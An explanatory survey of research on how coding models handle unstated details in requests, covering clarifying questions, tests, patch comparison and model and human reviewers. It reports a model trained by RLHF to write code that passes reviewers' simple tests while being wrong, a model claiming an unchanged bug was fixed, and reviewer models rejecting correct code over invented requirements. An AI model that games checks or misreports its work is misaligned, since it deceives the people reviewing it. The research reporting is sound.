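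Claude 3.5 flagged nearly every request as ambiguous on one set of 164 tasks. It flagged all the versions with an unclear phrase, and its reported precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged 162 of the 164 originals. Asking a model like this whether a request is ambiguous gives the user almost no information.

The models were better at flagging ambiguous requests than at identifying what made them ambiguous. For example, GPT-4 flagged 80.5% of one set of requests with a missing detail, but offered possible interpretations for only 21.3% of them. A user who is told only that a request is ambiguous still has to work out which detail is missing.

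Some of the false alarms may have been correct. For instance, the original task 7 does not specify letter case, but the benchmark would have counted it as a mistake if a model had pointed this out. The benchmark also had no way to reward models for telling important gaps from trivial ones, which is the distinction users need most.

All six models date from January 2025 or earlier, and none is the Claude version that asked so few questions in ClarifyCodeBench. The two results are still compatible. A model can nearly always find something unclear when prompted to look for it, but may treat its code as good enough when it can either ask or write code.

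### Coding agents with a user to ask

A coding agent can search the repository for missing information, such as the project's rule for letter case, before asking the user, but it can't look up what the user wants from a new feature.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied agents that had to fix real bugs. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub, and compared three conditions:

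- **Full:** the agent received the complete issue and hints from the developers' discussion.
- **Hidden:** it received a summary without the important details, and could not ask anything.
- **Interaction:** it received the same summary, and GPT-4o played a user who had the complete issue, the hints and the names of the files to change.

All six models fixed more issues with a user available than with the summary alone, up to 74% more, but none matched its result with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, reaching 89% of that result. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

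These figures are shares of the result with the full issue, although the paper once describes the 80% as the share of the gap between the summary and full-issue results that the questions closed. An agent that fixed 30% of issues with the summary, 40% after asking questions and 50% with the full issue would reach 80% of its full-issue result but close only half the gap. The paper's absolute figures also conflict. One table implies that Claude Sonnet 4 fixed about 62% of issues in the interactive condition, while the text gives no more than 46% for it.

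More importantly, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that the user had hidden details and that their first step should be to ask about them. When the researchers left this out, the models almost never asked. Qwen 3 Coder skipped the questions even with the original instruction, so it needed a compulsory question phase.

A second experiment tested whether agents ask at the right time. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary. A neutral prompt told it to ask if anything was unclear, and a stronger one told it that success depended on having all the details.

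| Model | Neutral: no question about a summary | Neutral: needless question about a full issue | Strong: no question about a summary | Strong: needless question about a full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
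| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

The stronger prompt helped Claude Sonnet 4 in both respects. It made Llama ask about nearly everything and had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder. DeepSeek-V2 asked less often, even though the prompt encouraged questions more strongly. An instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" can therefore work well with one model and do nothing for another.

The experiment counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that explored the code first and asked later would count as never asking. This could matter for the Claude Sonnet models, which tended to explore first when they were required to ask questions.

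### Good and bad questions

In these experiments too, asking more questions did not reliably yield more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six questions per issue and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Claude asked about the behaviour the user had seen, such as which method failed and on what input. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about code details that the person reporting the bug would not know. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any workarounds.

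Agents could also ask which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of the issues when it got this information and 37.9% when it did not. The agents chose when to ask, so the issues in the two groups may differ in other ways. Qwen 3 Coder did slightly worse when it had the file names. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that it often searched for the files anyway, so asking took up the user's time without saving the agent any.

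Agents sometimes succeeded without asking the user. In one hidden-detail task, Qwen 3 Coder had to correct how a program interpreted two-digit years. It recalled an internet standard and common programming practice, silently assumed that the existing cut-off was wrong, and wrote a fix that passed. The model may also have seen the original fix during training, since these projects are public.

The summaries were vaguer than most real requests because the researchers had told GPT-4o to remove so much detail that an agent could not solve the issue. Real incomplete issues more often contain error messages, file names or pieces of code. The extra vagueness probably makes asking questions look more valuable than it would be in everyday work. It should also make the gaps easier to notice, but many models still missed them.

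### Newer models and larger projects

Two benchmarks from October 2026 test newer models on whole programs. Both make asking questions part of the task, so they measure how well a model asks but not whether it would ask on its own.

In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave six models short requests for games, small applications and websites. The requests average 13 tokens, while the complete descriptions of the programs average 193 separate requirements. A model could ask questions for up to 20 rounds and then had to write its own description of the program. GPT-5.6 Sol played three types of user, based on real conversations with coding agents: one who answers precisely, one who stays vague, and one who changes their mind.

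On average, 45% of the questions to the precise user revealed at least one requirement, compared with 18% for the vague user and 21% for the one who changed their mind. GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after two or three rounds with the precise user but continued for 14 or 15 with the vague one. Only 8% of its questions to the vague user were useful, or roughly one per conversation.

GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless wrote the best descriptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest share of useful questions, wrote some of the worst. Besides asking useful questions, a model has to combine the answers and make good guesses about what they don't cover. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had an advantage because the same model played the user.

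The researchers then had Codex, OpenAI's current coding agent (not the 2021 model of that name), build the programs with GPT-5.6 Sol. They compared three starting points by each source benchmark's own score.

| Type of program | Short request | Description written without questions | Description written after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.012 | 0.273 | 0.418 |
| Small applications | 0.451 | 0.543 | 0.943 |
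| Websites | 0.271 | 0.384 | 0.659 |

Questions improved the result for all three types. In the middle column, the model had only the user's short request, but writing down its guesses before coding still raised the scores. These written guesses could also help a user find a wrong default before any code exists, but this experiment did not test that.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on their own with the same models running inside Codex and Claude Code. The agents asked a higher share of useful questions but wrote worse descriptions. With the precise user, the score for matching the requirements was 24.0% lower in Codex and 15.2% lower in Claude Code.

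*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent had to ask any questions before it started programming. One copy of the agent then built the software while another answered about five test questions on what the client wanted, so that the test questions couldn't reveal missing requirements to the copy doing the programming.

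GPT-6 Astra had the best results, scoring 87.5% on the questions about the client's wishes and producing software that passed every test on 67 of the 100 tasks. Mistakes about requirements compound, as silent defaults do. If a model had an independent 87.5% chance of getting each of five requirements right, it would get all five right only 51% of the time. The comparison is rough, partly because the score gives half marks for incomplete answers.

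Across the nine models, those that understood the client better also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89. This doesn't show that better questions caused better software, since a stronger model is likely to do well at both.

In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69.2% of the requirements that were missing from the first request and came up later did so in the first quarter of the conversation. Early questions could plausibly bring out many of these, but nearly a third came up after that, when an agent that may ask only at the start would already be programming.

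### When a question is worth its cost

Questions take time, and an agent that stops to ask while the user is away may wait for hours. Many questions are unnecessary because the default would have been right or the code already contains the answer. But a wrong default can spread to other parts of a program, and the user may discover it only after relying on the results.

A simple rule compares the two costs. Let *p* be the chance that the default is wrong, *R* the cost of finding and repairing it later, and *Q* the cost of the question. The model should ask if

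p × R > Q.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a late repair takes an hour. If the default has a 10% chance of being wrong, guessing adds an average of six minutes of repair time, so the model should ask. Asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above 3.3%. For a throwaway script that takes five minutes to repair, guessing with the same 10% chance of error adds only half a minute on average, so the question isn't worth asking.

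This version assumes that every question gets a useful answer. If the probability of a useful answer is *u*, the condition becomes u × p × R > Q. The results from Chen, Zhong and colleagues give rough values for *u* of 45% for a precise user and 18% for a vague one. In the one-hour example, the expected saving is 2.7 minutes with the precise user, so the question is still worthwhile, but only 1.1 minutes with the vague user, which is less time than the question takes.

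A model can also make a choice and tell the user about it. Suppose the user needs 15 seconds to read "This search ignores letter case", and correcting the choice then takes five minutes.

| What the model does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Chooses silently | 10% × 60 = 6 minutes |
| Asks first | 2 minutes |
| Chooses and states its assumption | 0.25 + 10% × 5 = 0.75 minutes |

Stating the assumption takes the least time here, but only if the user reads the note. If the user skips half of these notes, the expected time rises to about 3.4 minutes, and asking is faster. Asking is also safer when a program will do something that is hard to undo, such as merging customer records.

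All these calculations assume that the model has noticed the unstated detail. If it notices with probability *d* and then always asks, the expected cost is

d × Q + (1 − d) × p × R.

DeepSeek-V3.2 asked the key question on 30% of the ClarifyCodeBench tasks with one gap. If *d* is 30%, the time lost in the one-hour example is 4.8 minutes, compared with six for never asking and two for always asking. The model would miss most of the possible saving, however well it decides which of the gaps it notices to ask about.

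A model can also notice a detail and be too sure of its choice. If it estimates *p* from how often its own samples disagree, ten matching programs suggest a value near zero. When Richter and Papadakis tested GPT-4.1-mini on ambiguous MBPP tasks, 46% of such matches were wrong. At that rate, guessing would waste almost 28 minutes on average in the one-hour example, but a model following the rule would not ask.

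A fixed list of questions about letter case, ties, missing values and so on would not depend on the model detecting each gap. Claude Haiku 3.5 did something similar in the bug-fixing experiment, using the same three-question template for every issue. But six questions at two minutes each take 12 minutes. If each default has a 10% chance of causing an hour's work, guessing on all six would lead to 36 minutes of repairs on average, so asking would save time. If each repair takes only five minutes, the average falls to three minutes, and the user could reasonably find the questions annoying.

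## What tests and reviewers catch

A test or a review may still reveal a detail that nobody specified before the model wrote the code, because both compare the program with someone's idea of what it should do. They will miss the detail if the tester or reviewer makes the same assumption as the program, which can easily happen when one model writes both the program and the tests.

### Tests from the same model

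Suppose a model has written a case-sensitive contact search, and the user then asks it for tests. It might produce these two:

```python
assert search(["anna kovacs", "ben ito"], "anna") == ["anna kovacs"]
assert search(["Anna Berg"], "anna") == []
```

The program passes both tests. A search that ignores case would also pass the test with "anna kovacs", so that test doesn't check how the program handles letter case. The test with "Anna Berg" does more harm, because it turns the default into a requirement. If somebody later corrects the search, this test will fail and make the correction look like a mistake.

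Unit tests check one function on particular inputs. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on incomplete requests, points out that these tests pass when the developer and the model have both forgotten the same case.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which model-written tests favour a wrong program. An MBPP task asks for a function that returns true if a text "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The reference solution accepts exactly two groups of letters, as in "aa_bb". A language model wrote three programs and three tests for the task.

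| Program | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Lets the first group start with a capital | 3 |
| Accepts more than two groups, as in "aa_bb_cc" | 2 |
| Correct | 1 |

Two of the three tests check for the wrong result, so ranking programs by tests passed puts the correct one last. This is partly because the request is ambiguous. It doesn't specify the number of groups, and a very literal reader could accept even "Hello_world" because it contains "ello_world".

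### Property-based testing

A unit test covers only the inputs that its writer thought of. In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a general rule and a tool generates many inputs that might break it. For the contact search, one such rule is that changing the letter case of the query must not change the result. With Hypothesis, a Python library for this kind of testing, the rule takes a few lines:

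```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.text("abAB", min_size=1), min_size=1))
def test_letter_case(contacts):
    query = contacts[0]
    assert search(contacts, query) == search(contacts, query.swapcase())
```

Hypothesis generates lists of names from the letters a, b, A and B. The test searches each list for its first entry, then searches again with that entry's upper and lower case swapped. A case-sensitive search fails even on `["a"]`, because searching for "a" finds the name but searching for "A" doesn't. Nobody has to work out the correct result for any list.

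The rule covers only letter case, so a search for "anna" that returns Susanna Holm satisfies it, as long as a search for "ANNA" returns her too.

The test's inputs also matter. If Hypothesis generated the query independently of the contacts, most queries would match no contact, so both searches would return an empty list and even a case-sensitive search would satisfy the rule. If the test allows every Unicode letter, a search based on `lower()` fails on "ß", which `swapcase()` turns into "SS", and one based on `casefold()` fails on the Turkish "ı", which becomes "I" and then folds to "i". A developer thinking only of English names could discover both problems this way.

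Rules can be too weak. The example in *The Specification Spectrum* tests a sorting function by checking that no item in the result is larger than the next one. A function that always returned an empty list would pass.

A test for letter case catches the error only if somebody thought to state the rule. That person could also have put the rule in the request, but the test still checks whether the program follows it, now and after later changes. A model asked to supply the rules may repeat its case-sensitive default. For example, it may propose "Every result must contain the query", which holds for any case-sensitive search but fails when a program correctly finds Anna Berg for "anna".

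Anthropic has built an agent that proposes rules, writes Hypothesis tests for them and runs the tests. When a test fails, the agent has to decide whether it has found a real bug or should change the test. The answer is usually clear for a crash. But if the test and the program differ only in how they treat letter case, and neither the request nor the documentation mentions case, the agent has nothing to base the decision on.

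### Examples for the user to approve

Someone who would never think of a rule about letter case may still recognise a wrong result when they see one. TiCoder, the tool that Fakhoury and colleagues built, relies on this:

1. A model writes several programs and several tests for the request.
2. The tool runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that best divides the programs and asks the user whether the expected output is right.
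4. It discards the programs that contradict the answer, and can then ask about another test.
5. It shows the user the remaining programs and the approved tests.

If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, the test's score in step 3 is min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*). With ten programs, an even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.11, and unanimous agreement scores 0. So if all ten searches are case-sensitive, an example with "Anna" goes to the bottom of the list, and the user may never see it. Semantic collapse therefore weakens TiCoder much as it weakens ClarifyGPT. But if the user does see the example, their answer rules out all ten programs at once.

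In the user study, 15 programmers each did three tasks with three versions of the assistant. Every task came with five programs, four of them with bugs, and the programmer had to identify the correct one.

| What the programmer did | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Approved or rejected two examples, then compared the remaining programs | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
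| Supplied the output for two examples, then compared the remaining programs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is the only statistically significant difference in correctness, and none of the differences in time are significant. With 15 answers per version, neither 84% nor 64% corresponds to a whole number of answers, so these figures are probably estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

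One example, about letter case, gave true as the function's correct output for "Hello_world". Everyone asked to approve or reject this example rejected it. Of the five people asked to supply the output themselves, one answered "true".

Approving an example seems to be easier than completing it. Another task asked for the smallest number missing from a list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who saw the answer 0 accepted it, while half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. But Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had suggested it. If a user approves a wrong example, the tool discards the correct programs.

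The descriptions in this study were clear about the details that the examples tested, so participants knew, for instance, that the letters had to be lower case. The study shows that examples help people pick the right program when they already know what they want. The results are weaker evidence that an example will make someone think about a detail for the first time.

### Comparing a patch with the human fix

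Another way to find a wrong default is *differential testing*, which runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for different results. Semantic clustering does this with several samples, and SpotIt does it with a generated query and a reference query. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) applied it to SWE-bench Verified, the 500 GitHub issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used. For each issue, the benchmark accepts a patch (a change to the code) that passes the test files the developers changed when they fixed the issue.

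The researchers ran all of each project's tests on 877 accepted patches from three coding agents, and 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the human fix passed.

The researchers then used PatchDiff, a tool they had built. It gives GPT-4o mini the human patch, the generated patch and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times with each patch to remove tests whose results vary by chance. It found that 260 of the 877 generated patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the human ones.

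A difference does not prove that the generated patch is wrong, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand.

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

The 28.6% is a share of only the patches that behave differently, so it equals about 8.5% of all accepted patches. Wang and colleagues give a higher overall share of wrong patches, 11.0%, presumably because they also count patches that failed the projects' other tests.

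The uncertain cases are probably the closest to silent defaults. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of all accepted patches pass the tests but behave differently from the human fix, and careful readers can't tell whether those patches are wrong. Wang and colleagues describe some of the issues as underspecified. A project maintainer might know at once which behaviour they want.

Half of the patches that were certainly wrong did what the issue asked but broke something else. In one issue, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create a point when automatic evaluation was off, because it wrongly reported that the coordinates were imaginary. The generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates. The human fix repaired the check. The person who reported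 the bug had no reason to add that the check should still work.

An extra change in the generated patch explained the difference in 21 of the 77 cases, and a missing change explained it in only four. In 13 of the 21, the patch handled additional situations, such as unusual inputs. These additions resemble the unrequested ones in the bug study by Tambon and colleagues, and some could be improvements.

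PatchDiff can miss differences, so 29.6% is a minimum. It also needs a human-written fix to compare with, which someone asking for a new program doesn't have.

### Wrong patches that pass a project's tests

*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could reproduce 212 small changes to eight open-source C projects. Of these changes, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added small features. Each model received the file, the function name and the developer's description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers ran the project's tests where they could. Two doctoral students then inspected every patch and traced what it did on relevant inputs.

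GPT-4o's patches passed the tests in 124 of 143 cases, but the students judged only 69 of its 212 patches correct. These figures cover different sets of patches because one project has no tests and some code did not compile. Leaving out the project without tests gives a lower limit on the number of wrong patches that passed.

| Model | Passed the tests | Correct patches in the seven projects with tests | Wrong patches that passed |
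|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 of 143 | 60 | At least 64 |
| Ministral3 | 84 of 117 | 30 | At least 54 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 of 98 | 43 | At least 34 |

More than half of the GPT-4o patches that passed were wrong. The clearest case is FFmpeg, an audio and video processing project. All 56 of the GPT-4o patches that the researchers tested for FFmpeg passed, but only ten of the model's 75 FFmpeg patches were correct.

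Chong and colleagues explain that developers often fix a bug without adding a test for it. The existing tests passed before the fix, so they also pass if the model leaves the code unchanged. GPT-4o did this for 15 of the 212 changes, and Qwen3-Coder for 47. In one of GPT-4o's 15 cases, its output described the bug as fixed.

Most of these failures are plain errors, not silent defaults. But tests that give the same result whether or not a bug is fixed are unlikely to detect a questionable choice about ties or letter case.

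Comparing generated code with human code can also mislead. One description asked for a function that returns 0 when its input is not a JSON object, but the developer's function returns −1. All three models wrote code to return 0, as the description required, although their code failed to compile for other reasons.

The models in this study are old or small, and they could not run the tests or try again. A current coding agent should do better, at least on compile errors. But better models do not add the missing tests unless somebody asks for them.

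METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, found a similar gap with Claude 3.7 Sonnet working as an agent. The model's changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, but METR's reviewers read a subset of the changes and found none ready to merge. A change can need more work for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, so this result doesn't measure how often the model chose wrong defaults.

### Human reviewers

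People who review generated code tend to write only a few simple tests of their own. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when training rewards a model for code that passes such tests. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers people approve of.

In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train on directly, so they rewarded a small model, based on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, for passing the two simplest tests of each programming problem. Results on those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the human reviewers themselves.

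Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and did not know which version had written it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Incorrect programs judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. The students spent slightly more time on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless.

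Incorrect programs written before the training usually failed the first test a student wrote, while those written afterward could pass all three to five of a student's tests. In one example, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and often failed the student's first test. The later programs were also harder to read, so the students had to rely more on testing.

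The weak reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, more of its programs were correct, and the incorrect ones misled people far less often.

The programming part of the study covers one small model and ten reviewers, and its statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049). The problems also had precise descriptions, so the hidden errors were ordinary bugs, and any link to silent defaults is indirect. A reward based on a few simple tests favours programs that work on the inputs people usually try, and a wrong default shows up only on other inputs.

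### Models as reviewers

A second model can read far more code than a person can, but it accepts some wrong code and rejects some correct code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), eight models judged Java and Python functions from the CoderEval benchmark, given only the description and the code. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, accepted half of the wrong functions as correct.

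Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, studied the opposite mistake, rejecting correct code, by showing models only correct programs. GPT-4o recognised 52.4% of the HumanEval solutions as correct when asked for only a yes or no, and 11.0% when it also had to explain any problem and propose a fix. Asking it to describe the required behaviour and the code's behaviour separately, then compare them, raised the figure to 85.4%, though a model that approved every program would score 100%.

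Their follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), pairs each correct program with a faulty one. These are the HumanEval results for three of the five models:

| Model | Prompt | Correct programs rejected | Faulty programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | With explanation and fix | 73.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes or no | 26.2% | 2.4% |
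| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation and fix | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yes or no | 25.6% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation and fix | 34.1% | 5.5% |

The longer prompt made all three models stricter without making them better at telling correct programs from faulty ones. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are correct. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o with the short prompt would reject about ten faulty programs and 24 correct ones, so 71% of its rejections would be wrong. With the longer prompt, 87% would be wrong.

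GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs here, while GPT-4-turbo accepted half of those in the study by Crupi and colleagues. The gap may come from the type of error as well as the difference in models. Crupi and colleagues used mistakes that models had made, whereas the faulty HumanEval programs contain deliberately inserted bugs, such as a wrong operator. A model's mistakes are probably harder for another model to detect than inserted bugs.

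Jin and Chen also classified the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct programs. In 14.1% of 4,190 cases, the model had invented a requirement. An invented requirement could be useful when it concerns an unstated detail. If a reviewer rejects a case-sensitive contact search because names should match regardless of capitalization, this would count as a false rejection in the benchmark, but the user might be grateful. However, the objection would be mixed in with many others that don't matter.

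These experiments provide little evidence about how often a model reviewer finds a wrong default. When a reviewer is asked whether the code meets the request, it should answer yes if the program follows a reasonable reading of the request, even if the user wanted a different one.

### A general review or a specific question

Whether a review mentions a silent default may depend on how the question is worded. *The Bug That Shipped*, a newsletter article from Vagabond Research, describes an experiment in which five models wrote code for ten common situations and then reviewed it. In a general review, the models caught 13% of the serious faults that appear only once a program is in use, for example when several copies of it run at once. When the author asked about the specific situation, they caught all of these faults.

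In one task, the models wrote a program that runs scheduled jobs, such as sending a daily e-mail. The request doesn't say how many copies of the program will run, so assuming there is only one is a silent default. If a company runs two, customers get every e-mail twice. In a general review, four of the five models never mentioned this problem, and the fifth mentioned it 8% of the time. All five explained it when asked what would happen with two copies.

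The method note, posted under the name KatanaLarp (2026), lists Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, and more than 3,700 trials from March 2026. The models reviewed their code in the same session they wrote it in, so a fresh session or a different model might give different results. The 13% figure excludes faults in the code itself, such as faulty logic, which the models caught fairly reliably.

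The comparison is uneven because a question about two copies already points to the fault. The article also gives no results for correct code. A model that describes a disaster whenever someone asks about one would also score 100%, and this is a real possibility given the high rates of false rejection that Jin and Chen found. The experiment has only one author, so it is best treated as suggestive.

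For the contact search, the specific question would be what happens when someone types "anna" and the address book has "Anna". A model could hardly get this wrong, but a user who knows to ask it has already found the unstated detail. The article concedes that with the scheduled jobs and similar faults, too, a developer experienced enough to ask the right question would probably have noticed the problem without the model.
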